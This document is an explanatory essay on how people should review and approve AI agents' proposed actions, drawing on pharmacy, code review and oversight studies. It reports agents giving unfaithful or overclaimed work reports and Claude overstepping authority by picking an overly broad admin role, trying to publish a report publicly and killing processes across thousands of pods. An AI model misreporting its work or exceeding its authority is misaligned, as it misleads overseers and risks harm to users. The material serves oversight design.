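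After her refusal, the agent might propose a narrower command that deletes only accounts marked as dummies. She would need to fill in the blank again, just as a kernel reviewer's tag doesn't carry over to a substantially different patch. She also couldn't give this attestation for "always allow", since she can't have checked commands the agent hasn't written yet.

It also matters that her attestation doesn't guarantee results. She might find that the narrower command matches only dummies, approve it, and learn the next day that a developer had been using one of them to monitor the live checkout. Her attestation would still be true, though one could fairly question her judgement in not asking the developers first.

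Any attestation wording will lose its effect if people use it too often. Someone who fills in the blank forty times in a morning will start typing the same few words, much as some of the physicians in Zhou and colleagues' dictation study signed notes with gaps still in them. The attestation is more likely to make approvers check an action if a company requires it only for actions that could do serious harm and uses a simpler approval for the rest.

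### Four conditions for an approver

Whether someone can truthfully give this attestation depends on their situation as well as their diligence. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person who oversees an AI system can reliably reduce its risks only if they meet four conditions:

- *Causal power.* The person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work is only a "pseudo-option".
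- *Epistemic access.* The person knows enough about the situation, including what the risk is and which action would reduce it. They don't need to know everything.
- *Self-control.* The person can decide on any of the courses open to them and follow through. A job so dull that a normal person's mind can't help wandering fails this condition.
- *Fitting intentions.* The person wants to reduce the risk.

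For the administrator, causal power means that the deletion stops if she refuses. If the agent can get the same result through a different tool, or a manager routinely overrules her to keep reports on time, she has only a pseudo-option. Epistemic access means being able to find the number 212. Approval fatigue weakens self-control, so the same administrator might meet that condition at nine in the morning and fail it at five in the afternoon, after two hundred requests. An appointment letter therefore can't establish that she will always meet it.

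Sterz and colleagues also argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are together sufficient for moral responsibility. If they are right, a company that wants someone to be responsible for a decision has to give them the power, the information and the conditions to make it, not just put their name under it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn about arrangements that give people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm". People seem to notice when they lack that agency. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of human oversight involving a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to the crash, than those who had one. These feelings don't settle who was responsible, but an approver who thinks refusing would change nothing has little reason to look closely.

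Fitting intentions depend on the design of the work as well as on a person's character. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check everything, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches such as concentrating on borderline cases or the AI's known weaknesses. They also wanted a clear account of their role and responsibilities. Because these were design workshops, they show what people found tolerable, not which approach catches the most errors. Tolerability still matters, because a person who has come to hate the job is unlikely to keep doing it carefully.

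### Competence and independence

An approver may be competent to judge only part of an action. Overseers can be experts in the subject or people specially trained to detect AI failures, and either kind may lack what the other knows. The shop's administrator understands deletion commands but may not know why an old account with no orders has to stay, while the customer service manager knows why but can't read the command. Sometimes both need to review the action. Kernel developers let an Acked-by from the maintainer of one part of the code cover only that part, and a company could likewise record which question each approver answered.

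Mitchell and colleagues write that experts also rely too much on AI, especially slightly outside their own field, as when an experienced developer uses an agent to write code in an unfamiliar language. This is a reason to appoint approvers for particular kinds of action rather than by seniority. An excellent programmer may be a poor choice to approve payments and may not realise it.

Mitchell and colleagues also propose that nobody should approve an AI system's output if they benefit from its approval. Taken literally, this would disqualify almost everyone who uses an agent, since people use agents to get results they want. The proposal makes more sense as a rule about who bears the harm. If a user lets an agent reorganise their own holiday photographs, they gain from a good result and suffer from a bad one, so they have reason to weigh both. In the shop, the employee gets his report on time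 if the deletion goes ahead, but the 212 customers bear the loss if it is wrong, so someone else should approve it. GitHub's rule that the person who set Copilot to work can't supply a required approval rests on a similar idea.

An approver who didn't request an action can still gain from approving it, as the administrator would if her bonus depended on how many requests she cleared. Mitchell and colleagues therefore want companies to remove productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. The proposed attestation doesn't require approvers to declare that they are disinterested, because people are bad judges of that and the company can more easily check who requested an action and how it pays the approver.

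### Keeping the skill

An approver who was competent when appointed may not remain competent. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that the more a system does by itself, the less its operator practises, and the less prepared the operator is when the system fails. Mitchell and colleagues take up this argument, which she called the "irony of automation". An administrator who used to write deletion commands every week and now only approves them is losing the practice that made her a good approver.

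Some of the best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that, at the end of 2021, introduced an AI system for spotting adenomas. They compared examinations from the three months before its introduction with those that doctors later did without the AI.

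Before they started using the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months after, when working without it, they found at least one in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so the drop was not due to beginners failing to learn.

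The drop may have causes other than loss of skill. The study was observational, and the patients in the two periods may have differed in ways that the researchers couldn't adjust for. The doctors were also busier in the second period, with 1,382 examinations in the study, 734 of them using AI, compared with 795 in the first. Hurried or tired doctors might well find fewer growths. Spotting an adenoma on a video is also rather different from working out what a command will delete. It would be a mistake to apply the six-point drop to approvers, but the study does suggest that a few months could be enough for a loss of skill to matter.

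Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI, and that companies rotate them between assisted and unassisted work. For the shop, this might mean that the administrator writes and runs the deletions herself one week every two months. This takes time, and nobody yet knows how much practice an approver needs. A company could start with a modest amount and increase it if its approvers begin to miss things in audits.

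### Finding enough approvers

Conditions like these could leave a company with hardly anyone who may approve an agent's actions. If the only qualified administrator is on holiday, either the agents stop or somebody unqualified approves their actions, and a busy company would probably choose the second, so a code that is too strict to follow might lead to worse approvals than a looser one.

Linux kernel developers debated in 2007 who should be able to review patches. H. Peter Anvin saw no reason why an "unimportant" person couldn't review one. Another developer agreed, adding that the kernel was getting too few reviews and that an unknown reviewer could be building up the expertise of a valued developer. The kernel still lets any interested person offer a Reviewed-by tag if they have done the work, although a tag from someone with a record of thorough reviews makes a patch more likely to be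 accepted.

This openness works because a maintainer later decides whether to accept the patch, and can give a stranger's review the weight it deserves. At an approval gate, there is often nobody to check the approval before the agent acts on it. So a trainee could examine the shop's deletion and fill in the attestation, but the administrator should confirm it before the command runs. This saves her little time at first, but eventually gives the shop a second approver. Under Medicare's primary care exception, residents similarly needed at least six months of training before they could see patients without the teaching physician present.

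Companies can also divide the work. Gaube and colleagues describe arrangements in which one person monitors individual outputs, a subject expert reviews borderline cases and developers study the system's behaviour over time. These people don't all need the same qualifications. The number of approvers a company needs depends on how many requests reach them, and an automated reviewer can sharply reduce the number of requests, as in OpenAI's snapshot of Codex. Finding a qualified person for a handful of decisions is much easier than finding one for hundreds, but this helps only if the automated reviewer lets through few actions that the person would have stopped.

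Many people who answer prompts from their own agents will never meet these conditions. A code could offer them a weaker statement, closer to Acked-by: "I want this done, and I haven't checked how." This is honest, and it may be enough when the agent is handling the user's own photographs. But the company running the agent should then stop counting that user's approval as a safety check.

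## What must be checked before approving

An approver who certifies that she has checked an action needs to know what counts as checking it. Hospital pharmacists and code reviewers also examine work that somebody else prepared and that is usually fine, and both have worked out which questions to ask and in what order.

### How a pharmacist checks an order

In American hospitals, a pharmacist normally reviews a doctor's order before anyone gives the patient the medicine. The pharmacist evaluates the patient's kidney function, age, sex, weight, allergies and other medicines, as well as the drug's dose, route (by mouth or into a vein, for example), frequency and duration (Shermock, Shermock and Schepel, 2023, *Closed-Loop Medication Management with an Electronic Health Record System*).

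Suppose a doctor orders the antibiotic gentamicin for an 82-year-old woman, at a common adult intravenous dose every eight hours. The pharmacist sees from the patient's lab results that her kidneys are working poorly. The kidneys clear gentamicin from the body, so at that frequency the drug would build up and could damage her hearing. He also checks her weight, because the dose depends on it, and looks for other medicines that strain the kidneys. Then he tells the doctor the kidney result and asks whether she wants a longer gap between doses. She may not have seen the result, or she may have a reason for the order that he doesn't know about.

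A drug order can look normal by itself and still be wrong for the patient. The pharmacist finds the fault by comparing the order with the patient's record, and most of his work is looking things up outside the order. An approver who reads an agent's command carefully but never looks at the database it will run on can miss the same kind of fault.

Nurses can't take routine medicines out of the hospital's electronic cabinets until a pharmacist has verified the order. In an emergency, when waiting could harm the patient, a nurse can override the cabinet to get a drug such as an antidote. The override then appears in the patient's record so that staff can match it to a doctor's order. At the bedside, the nurse scans barcodes to confirm the patient, drug, dose, time and route. Shermock and colleagues point out that this scan relies on the order being correct. Software that confirms an agent ran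 exactly the command the approver saw likewise relies on that command being correct.

### How a programmer reviews a change

Suppose an agent has opened a pull request to stop the shop's checkout from charging for delivery twice. The reviewer first reads the customer complaint that led to the change, so that she knows its purpose. She then reads the *diff*, a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code, and checks whether it deals with the complaint and whether it does anything else. Next she looks at the tests. A test that passes on both the old and new code is no evidence that the agent fixed anything. Finally she looks for side effects, such as a refund program that uses the same delivery calculation and will now pay back the wrong amount.

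In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 63% of developers said they compared an agent's code with the requirements, 56% inspected the diff and 38% relied on automated tests. Large changes, or changes spread over many files, were hard to review for 55% of them, and 51% had trouble spotting problems in code that looked plausible. When a change is too large to read, the reviewer can send it back and ask for several smaller ones, each with a single purpose. This used to take a colleague an afternoon, but an agent can often do it in minutes.

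The command "Delete every account that matches this pattern" is short, but an approver can't tell from the text which accounts it covers. She can ask the agent to list the matching account numbers first and then propose deleting the accounts on that list, so that she approves a list she can inspect rather than a rule.

If an agent's work is split into pieces that are too small, a reviewer can miss harm that comes from several actions together. Hossain and colleagues describe the case of an auditor's invoice file, in which each step looked harmless but the combination caused harm. Mitchell and colleagues recommend letting the agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing the whole unit as a diff, so that the reviewer can judge related actions together. A sensible size is probably the smallest piece that can be understood on its own.

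The developers who reviewed code carefully were generally not much more careful about approving actions. But Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected diffs were less likely than others to approve destructive commands, or access to secrets, personal data or production settings, without close review. Cautious people may just be more likely to check both diffs and requests. Wu and colleagues suggest, however, that a diff helps because it gives the developer something concrete to check. If so, a request for any other kind of action should come with something similar.

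### Six questions about an action

The two procedures have a good deal in common, and together they suggest six questions for the approver of an agent's action:

1. *What did the person ask for?* The approver should read the original instruction, because the agent's restatement of it may already contain the mistake.
2. *What exactly will change?* The answer should name the files, records, settings or sums of money, with numbers.
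3. *How far do the effects reach?* Other programs, other people and later steps may depend on whatever the action changes.
4. *Can anyone undo it?* If so, the approver should know who, how quickly and what would still be lost.
5. *Does the agent have the authority?* The instruction has to cover this action, and the person who gave it must have been entitled to.
6. *What happens if nobody does it now?* Sometimes waiting costs nothing, and sometimes it is the most dangerous choice.

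Anthropic describes three actions by its internal agents that its automated reviewer stopped, and each would fail at least one of these questions. In the first, Claude was asked to set up read-only access to billing and chose a role with full administrative control, a much larger change than the person had requested. In the second, an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, though it only had authority to save it. In the third, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (the units in which a cluster of computers runs its software), a reach wide enough that an approver should have refused for that reason alone.

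It is easy to confuse an agent's authority to act with its technical ability to act. An agent may have a login that lets it delete records because it needed that login for another job. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems distinguish what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended. Practitioners already use this distinction, as 67.3% of those surveyed said they were less likely to grant a request that didn't fit the task. Fit alone is a weak test, however, because deleting test accounts fits the task of tidying a database even if nobody authorized the deletion.

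The last question, which comes from the pharmacist's emergency exceptions, is whether delay would cause harm. Usually it only makes the agent finish later, though a waiting prompt makes an action feel urgent because the agent's work stops until somebody answers. But if an agent asks to disable a stolen password, an approver who takes an hour over the other five questions gives the thief another hour to use it.

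### The test accounts

The shop's employee wants correct figures in the monthly sales report, and deleting the dummy accounts is only one way to get them.

To find out what the deletion would change, the database administrator counts the records that match its condition. In SQL, the language most such databases use, the agent's command might be `DELETE FROM customers WHERE email LIKE '%test%'`, where each percent sign stands for any characters. She replaces the beginning to get `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM customers WHERE email LIKE '%test%'`. This changes nothing, takes a few seconds and returns 252. The shop's developers created only 40 dummy accounts, so she can't explain the other 212. She lists some of them and sees addresses containing "contest" and "greatest", which also match the condition.

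She spotted the fault from the count because she knew roughly what number to expect. Someone who didn't might have found 252 test accounts plausible. The count would also have failed as a check if the pattern had matched only two real customers, since most people expecting 40 would accept 42. A better query would count the matching accounts that have ever made a real payment. That number should be zero for test accounts, so even one would be a reason to stop.

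Some databases are set up so that deleting a customer also deletes that customer's orders. If this one is, the tidy-up would remove 212 people's purchases from the sales report it was meant to improve. The shop may be able to undo the deletion from last night's backup, but restoring the whole backup would wipe out today's orders, so somebody would have to restore the lost accounts one by one. The administrator should also ask whether anyone has ever restored from that backup successfully.

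The employee may ask for a tidy database, but he probably has no authority to destroy customer records. If nobody deletes anything, the only problem is that 40 dummy accounts appear in the report. After these checks, the decision is easy, and the administrator can send back a better proposal: either filter the dummy accounts out of the report, or mark them as inactive and delete them in a month if nobody has missed them.

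She should run her queries shortly before the deletion, because new customers with matching addresses may sign up if the request waits over a weekend. Approving a fixed list of account numbers avoids this problem.

### How deep to check

Nobody can do all these checks for every file an agent asks to open, so the depth of checking has to vary, as it does in hospitals. Shermock and colleagues report that some *high-alert* medicines, those for which a mistake is especially dangerous, may require an independent second check documented in the patient's record.

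For an agent's action, the depth should depend on how much harm it could do and how easily someone could reverse it. Anthropic combined the two when it graded harm on a scale from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file in the user's own workspace scored 0, deleting rows from a production database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. A single scale is convenient for research, but an approver does better to keep stakes and reversibility apart, because they call for different evidence:

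| | Easy to undo | Hard or impossible to undo |
|---|---|---|
| **Little at stake** | Check that the action fits the task (renaming a draft) | Also read exactly what will happen (sending a routine e-mail) |
| **Much at stake** | Ask all six questions and confirm that the undo works (putting a new version of the website live) | Ask all six, gather one's own evidence and bring in a second person (deleting customer records) |

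Some actions in the top left corner may not need an approver at all, depending on where the company puts its gates.

It is easy to misclassify an action. Salerno and colleagues found that 98.1% of the people they surveyed were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds. This is mostly sensible, since reading a file doesn't alter it. But if the file contains a password or medical records, the agent may then copy them into a message or send them to an outside service, and nobody can undo that. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 21% of developers often approved the reading of secrets or other sensitive files without close review.

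The same command can be routine in one situation and harmful in another. Uploading code to a team's private store is routine, for example, but uploading it to a public one may be a leak. Anthropic's automated reviewer now checks whether the destination is public or private, and it looks for unsaved work before a command that would discard it. Approvers should do the same, so they can't rely on a list of dangerous command names to decide how closely to look.

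### Evidence that doesn't come from the agent

Agents often misreport their work, so the quickest way to answer the six questions, asking the agent, is unreliable. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". It had uploaded the work to the main project, but the pull request the user cared about was tracking a different copy. Another agent raised a limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see everything, but the page still requested only 100. Both reports were convincing partly because the agents had done real work. Of the unfaithful claims that the paper classifies, 69.3% overstated what the agent's work had accomplished.

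An agent's report that it has checked something is no more reliable than its report that it has done something. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes tests in which agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, between 59% and 96% of the incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. So if the administrator asks the agent to make sure that all 252 accounts are dummies, its answer doesn't count as a check.

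*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of users' accounts of failures, counts 679 reports (10.3%) in which an agent misrepresented the actions it had performed, and 213 (3.2%) in which it misrepresented the environment it was working in. These figures don't measure how often agents mislead their users, because people tend to post about failures rather than routine use. Misrepresentations of the environment are particularly relevant before an approval, when an approver may rely on a statement such as "a backup exists".

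An agent can also mislead without misreporting what it did. The shop's agent might run the count correctly but wrongly label the result "252 test accounts", because it based the label on the same assumption that produced the faulty command. If asked to double-check, the agent may just repeat the assumption.

Some approvers look at the agent's reasoning, the text that many models write while they work out what to do. Among Salerno and colleagues' respondents, 67.0% said they checked the reasoning, the logs or the agent's sequence of steps. Reasoning can be useful, but it is becoming less dependable. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The full paper, *Evidence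 & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more capable. An approver should follow up a remark such as "not sure these are all dummies", but she can't conclude from the absence of such remarks that there was nothing to doubt.

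Better evidence comes from the system that the action will change, through a route that the agent can't write to. This could be the administrator's own query or a log kept by the database, but not a figure that the agent typed into its request. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), a study of how developers work with coding agents, similarly treats asking an agent for a test and running a test oneself as different kinds of evidence. The distinction also applies to AI reviewers. A second model that reads only the first one's summary can't find the 212 customers, while one that queries the database might.

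Many approvers can't write a query. For them, the deployer has to set up ordinary software that runs the count and shows the result next to the request.

### Writing down one's own view first

People find it hard to judge even good evidence fairly after reading somebody else's conclusion. *Anchoring* is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before they have formed their own. An administrator who has read "remove test accounts" will tend to read the list of 252 as a list of test accounts, and she may overlook "contest" because she is looking for "test" and finds it there. Explanations can act as anchors too, so a friendly note beside a command may help people understand it but also make them less likely to question it.

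As a remedy, Mitchell and colleagues propose that people record their own view or decision before they see the agent's recommendation. In the shop, the screen could first show the administrator the employee's instruction and a notice that the agent's proposed action would delete some accounts. She would write "about 40, all created by our developers", and only then see the command, the agent's description and the count. The count would exceed her estimate by 212, and she would find that difference much harder to ignore than a vague feeling that something is off.

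She should write a prediction that could turn out wrong. "Probably fine" wouldn't help, because no count could show it to be wrong. For actions with nothing to count, Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking the reviewer a question such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" Here the assumption is that every address containing "test" belongs to a dummy account, which looks doubtful once somebody writes it down.

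Making this estimate takes time, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that users dislike systems designed to make them rely less on AI. The approver can also become anchored to her own estimate. If the developers had created 250 dummies and nobody had told the administrator, she might hold up a correct deletion. Clearing that up would take one question to the developers, which seems worth the trouble when customer records are at stake but not when the agent proposes to rename a draft.

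### What a second reviewer adds

Companies often require two approvals for dangerous kinds of actions. How much this helps depends on how good the reviewers are and whether they make the same mistakes.

If two reviewers each miss a share *m* of harmful actions, and their misses are independent, both will miss a share of *m* × *m*. Anthropic's paid testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and missed 86.4%, so two such reviewers would together miss about 75% (0.864 × 0.864). Two reviewers who each miss 10% would together miss only 1%. Adding a second, similar reviewer therefore cuts the share missed by 90% when both are careful, but by only about 14% when both are inattentive. It would take 16 independent reviewers like Anthropic's testers to do as well as one person who misses 10%.

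Reviewers' misses are rarely independent. If *r* is the correlation between them, where 0 means independent and 1 means that they always miss the same actions, the share that both miss is *m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*):

| Each reviewer misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, if *r* is 0.5 | Both miss, if *r* is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86.4% | 75% | 81% | 86.4% |
| 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 10% |

Approvers can make the same mistakes because they see the same information. If two people see only the words "remove test accounts", both will probably approve, and so will a third. Some harmful actions are also harder to recognise than others. Anthropic's testers did worst on the commands that its automated reviewer missed.

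Reliance on the other reviewer does more damage. Suppose both reviewers could miss as little as 10%, but the second examines only one request in five and otherwise trusts the first one's approval. Together they miss 8.2%, so the company pays for two reviewers but does little better than with one careful reviewer. The pair misses even more if the first reviewer also relaxes because somebody else will look. Once each misses about 32%, the pair misses 10% even if their misses are independent, the same as one careful person working alone.

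A company can reduce these problems by giving the two reviewers different evidence and having the second decide before seeing the first one's answer. For example, the administrator might run the payment query while the customer service manager looks through a sample of the names. Adding a second reviewer also means that more requests are refused when they are harmless. If each reviewer wrongly refuses 5% of harmless requests and either can block an action, together they will block nearly 10%. This is another reason to reserve double approval for actions that are both serious and hard to undo.

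### Pharmacists who recheck what software has approved

A person who reviews actions that an automated reviewer has already passed is also a second reviewer. Hospitals have some experience with this arrangement. Before Helsinki University Hospital introduced a new record system between 2018 and 2021, people discussed replacing pharmacists' medication reviews with the system's warning software. According to Shermock and colleagues, ordering errors increased after the change, partly because the new system made them more visible. Doctors and nurses now want pharmacists to verify orders at weekends as well.

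Chen, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of pharmacist oriented mode on risk control*, report figures from a centre in Guangxi, China, that mixes intravenous drugs for a large hospital. In 2018, software reviewed the prescriptions, and the centre identified 94 improper ones out of 39,798 (0.24%). In the year from June 2019, pharmacists also rechecked by hand the prescriptions that the software had approved, and the centre identified 400 improper ones out of 39,810 (1.00%). The biggest relative increases were in prescriptions with the wrong dosing frequency (from 2 to 45) and the wrong route of administration (from 7 to 49).

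If doctors made as many mistakes in both periods, the older process must have missed at least three quarters of them. But other things changed besides the pharmacists' recheck. The same pharmacists worked in both periods, but in the second one doctors had to submit most prescriptions a day ahead, which gave the pharmacists more time. Staff also updated the software regularly, and pharmacists sent doctors a monthly analysis of their mistakes. Chen and colleagues think the software updates and earlier deadlines probably explain the increase. They don't separate what the software flagged from what the pharmacists found, so we can't tell how much the recheck contributed. Nobody established how many improper prescriptions there were, so neither percentage is the share of them that was caught, and some of the increase could reflect stricter judgement.

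The centre also introduced second checks in the mixing room, where a colleague inspected each filled syringe before the drug went into the bag. Mixing errors fell from 250 in 39,208 preparations (0.64%) to 29 in 39,215 (0.07%). The centre again made other changes at the same time, including larger print on the labels and extra staff at busy times, so the second checks may not explain the whole fall. But the colleague checked each syringe while it could still be thrown away, and an approver's second check likewise needs to happen while the agent's action can still be stopped.

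Chen and colleagues attributed the old process's failure to catch improper prescriptions to outdated software, too little time and overdependence on the software. They also explain that pharmacists could relate a prescription to the patient's laboratory tests or scans, which the software couldn't do. An approver who comes after an automated reviewer should likewise begin with whatever the program had no access to. In the shop, that might mean asking the developers which dummy accounts they still use.

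## Which actions should reach a human approver

If the six questions take an administrator ten minutes per request, she can answer them for at most 48 requests in an eight-hour day. In OpenAI's snapshot of Codex, 720 of 10,000 actions would have needed an answer under manual approval. Checking those would take 120 hours at ten minutes each, or six hours at thirty seconds each, but thirty seconds is barely enough to read a long command. However conscientious approvers are, they can only meet a duty to check if the deployer, who decides what the software refers to them, sends most actions elsewhere.

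### Severity, reversibility and whether a person can judge

One of IMDA's case studies covers Dayos, a Singapore-based automation company that put an agent in charge of its internal IT requests. Before the agent went live, Dayos scored every type of request on three questions. How bad would a mistake be? Can the action be undone? Is it realistic for a person to review it at each step? The scores put each type into one of three tiers:

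| Tier | Share of requests | Examples | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests | The agent acts once the user confirms, and a reviewer audits a sample biweekly |
| Moderate severity, partly reversible | 30% | Changes to the chart of accounts, failed connections between systems | The agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, which a qualified engineer must approve |
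| High severity, hard to reverse | 10% | Production deployments, security changes | People do the work, and the agent doesn't touch it |

The engineers approve only the middle tier. Dayos bars the agent from the most dangerous tenth of the work, so those actions never reach an approver. Many companies would instead rely on an approver for those actions, which assumes that she would spot a bad one.

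A rough formula shows why the third question matters. The expected benefit of reviewing a request is *p* × *c* × *L*, where *p* is the chance that the request is harmful, *c* is the chance that the approver catches a harmful request, and *L* is the loss if it goes through. Suppose one customer deletion in 1,000 is harmful, a harmful one costs the shop $100,000, and the administrator would catch half of the harmful ones. Each review then saves $50 on average, well above the $10 that ten minutes of her time would cost at $60 an hour. If a harmful deletion costs only $500, the average saving is 25 cents. If she can't understand the command, *c* is close to zero and the review is worth almost nothing, however large the loss. The company should then find someone who can judge the action, have the agent propose it in a form that people can judge, or forbid it.

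Severity raises *L* and reversibility lowers it. A company can often make an action more reversible. The shop could let its agent deactivate accounts but not delete them, and have a separate program delete deactivated accounts after 30 days. Most of the requests to delete customer records would then not need to reach the administrator.

People can easily overestimate how reversible an action is. Dayos counts password resets as fully reversible, but if the agent resets a password for an impostor, an engineer can only lock the account again. The engineer can't undo the impostor's access to anything read in the meantime, and an audit may not find the mistake for days. The case offers a useful method for sorting requests, but IMDA's account gives no error rates for any tier, so it isn't evidence that Dayos put each request in the right one.

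Sorting actions by type also misses unusual actions within an ordinary type. IMDA therefore recommends asking for approval when an agent does something unusual, such as opening a database outside its job or choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Similarly, if a developer has permanently allowed commands that fetch a page of documentation, Tencent's CodeBuddy can still ask again when one of those commands also writes an unexpected file.

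IMDA also suggests letting users set their own limits, such as requiring approval for purchases above a certain amount. If a $100 limit applies only to single purchases, an agent can make ten purchases of $90 without approval, even if no one intends to evade the limit. A limit on the running total prevents this. IMDA advises denying new kinds of action by default when no policy covers them.

### A model of an overloaded reviewer

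Referring too little lets harmful actions run unseen. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models how referring too much can also let them through. In the model, the reviewer's reliability at the *n*-th review is

*r*(*n*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

where *C* is the number of reviews that the reviewer can do at full reliability. If *C* is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25 requests. Each further request costs two percentage points, so reliability is 0.5 at the 50th request and 0.2 at the 65th, where it stays.

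A dangerous action that arrives as the 25th request is therefore certain to be caught. If the software also refers 25 harmless actions ahead of it, the dangerous action arrives as the 50th request and has a 50% chance of getting through.

Turan applied this curve to 125 actions by coding agents, chosen to include many hard cases. Turan labelled 83 of them dangerous: 31 that the agent should never take and 52 that needed human approval. Fixed rules and an AI model gave each action a risk score. Actions at or above a threshold went to the simulated reviewer, and the rest ran without review. Turan then varied the threshold to find what share of actions to refer so that the fewest dangerous ones got through, either because they scored below the threshold or because the reviewer missed them.

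| Reviews at full reliability (*C*) | Best share of actions to refer | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through when everything is referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With *C* at 25, referring 64% of actions to the reviewer let 42% of the dangerous actions through. Referring every action let 57% of the dangerous ones through, because the reviewer handled nearly half of the queue at the lowest reliability.

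The reviewers in this study are simulated, and the result follows from the reliability curve Turan chose for them, as the paper acknowledges. If reliability stayed at the same level all day, however low, referring more actions would always catch more of the dangerous ones. There is some evidence that reliability does fall, since Anthropic's paid testers caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session. But they caught only about 17% at the start, whereas the model assumes a fresh reviewer catches everything. The 64% figure is therefore not a suitable target for a real approval gate.

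The result also depends on the order of the queue. If the reviewer saw the riskiest actions first, extra low-risk actions would go to the back and wouldn't delay dangerous ones until the reviewer was tired. Referring every action would then do no worse than referring only some. Companies can't fully sort the queue because agents are waiting for answers, but they can move a deletion of customer data ahead of forty file edits.

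Turan also had an AI model play three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance, and label the same 125 actions. Their agreement was only moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, while the cautious one called 45 safe. A model playing these roles is a poor substitute for real reviewers, but real ones are also unlikely to agree perfectly. Setting a threshold for referral therefore means deciding how much risk to accept. Somebody in the company should make that decision deliberately, because otherwise the company accepts whatever level of risk comes with the vendor's default settings.

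### Pharmacy's argument over routine orders

Hospital pharmacists have debated a similar question for years. *Design and evaluation of an electronic prospective medication order review system* (Ojha, Anderson and colleagues) traces the debate to a 2009 article by Flynn. Flynn argued that making pharmacists acknowledge almost every order, including low-risk, standardised ones that need little thought, takes them away from work that would help patients more.

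Dakwa and colleagues later tested whether pharmacists spend longer on more complex orders. On average, the pharmacists took 8 seconds over simple orders, 24 over moderately complex ones and 19 over the most complex. With only 30 orders in each group and widely varying times, the main analysis couldn't establish a difference. Dakwa and colleagues estimated that releasing the simple orders without review would save about 4 to 8 seconds per order, which adds up in a hospital with thousands of orders a day. Eight seconds is also very little time to consider a patient's kidneys, weight, allergies and other medicines. The pharmacist's approval of simple orders therefore adds less than it appears to, because these orders either need little checking or get little.

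Ojha and colleagues wrote rules for releasing orders for ten common medicines without a pharmacist's review. They ran the rules in the background at Mayo Clinic hospitals for five days in April 2022, while pharmacists reviewed the same orders as usual and couldn't see the results. Pharmacists passed 13,133 orders and changed or stopped another 271. The rules would have released 7,388 of the orders that pharmacists passed and 105 of those they changed or stopped.

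Pharmacists had passed 98.6% of the orders that the rules would have released, but they passed 98.0% of all orders, so releasing orders at random would have scored nearly as well. A more informative figure is that the rules would have released 39% of the orders that pharmacists changed or stopped. Most of these cases seem to have been minor. Nearly half were changes to the timing of a dose, and 19 were duplicates where the rules and the pharmacist had each kept a different copy. The researchers found no case that suggested a significant safety problem. A company that tests a sorting rule should likewise look at which problems the rule misses and how serious they are.

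The Children's Hospital of Fudan University in Shanghai already uses software that gives each prescription warning a level from 1 to 7 (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Establishment and application of China's first pediatric rational medication intelligent decision system*). At levels 1 to 5, the doctor sees a reminder and the prescription goes through. At level 7, where there is evidence of serious harm, the software blocks the prescription and the doctor has to change it. Only level 6 prescriptions go to a pharmacist. These include doses outside the usual range but within the absolute limits, which might be right for a particular child. The doctor has to write down a reason, and the pharmacist either accepts it or sends the prescription back with an explanation.

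The levels depend on the patient as well as the drug. In one example, a doctor prescribed an ordinary dose of an allergy medicine for a five-year-old. The child's latest blood tests showed poor kidney function, so the software stopped the prescription and recommended half the dose, once a day instead of twice.

About 4% of prescriptions now need manual review. That is still more than 7,000 a month, but a pharmacist who sees only these has a much better chance of thinking about each one. Wu, Zheng and colleagues have no data on false alarms or on how often doctors override the software, and they don't count how many harmful prescriptions it released. The 4% figure therefore measures the pharmacists' workload and is weak evidence about safety.

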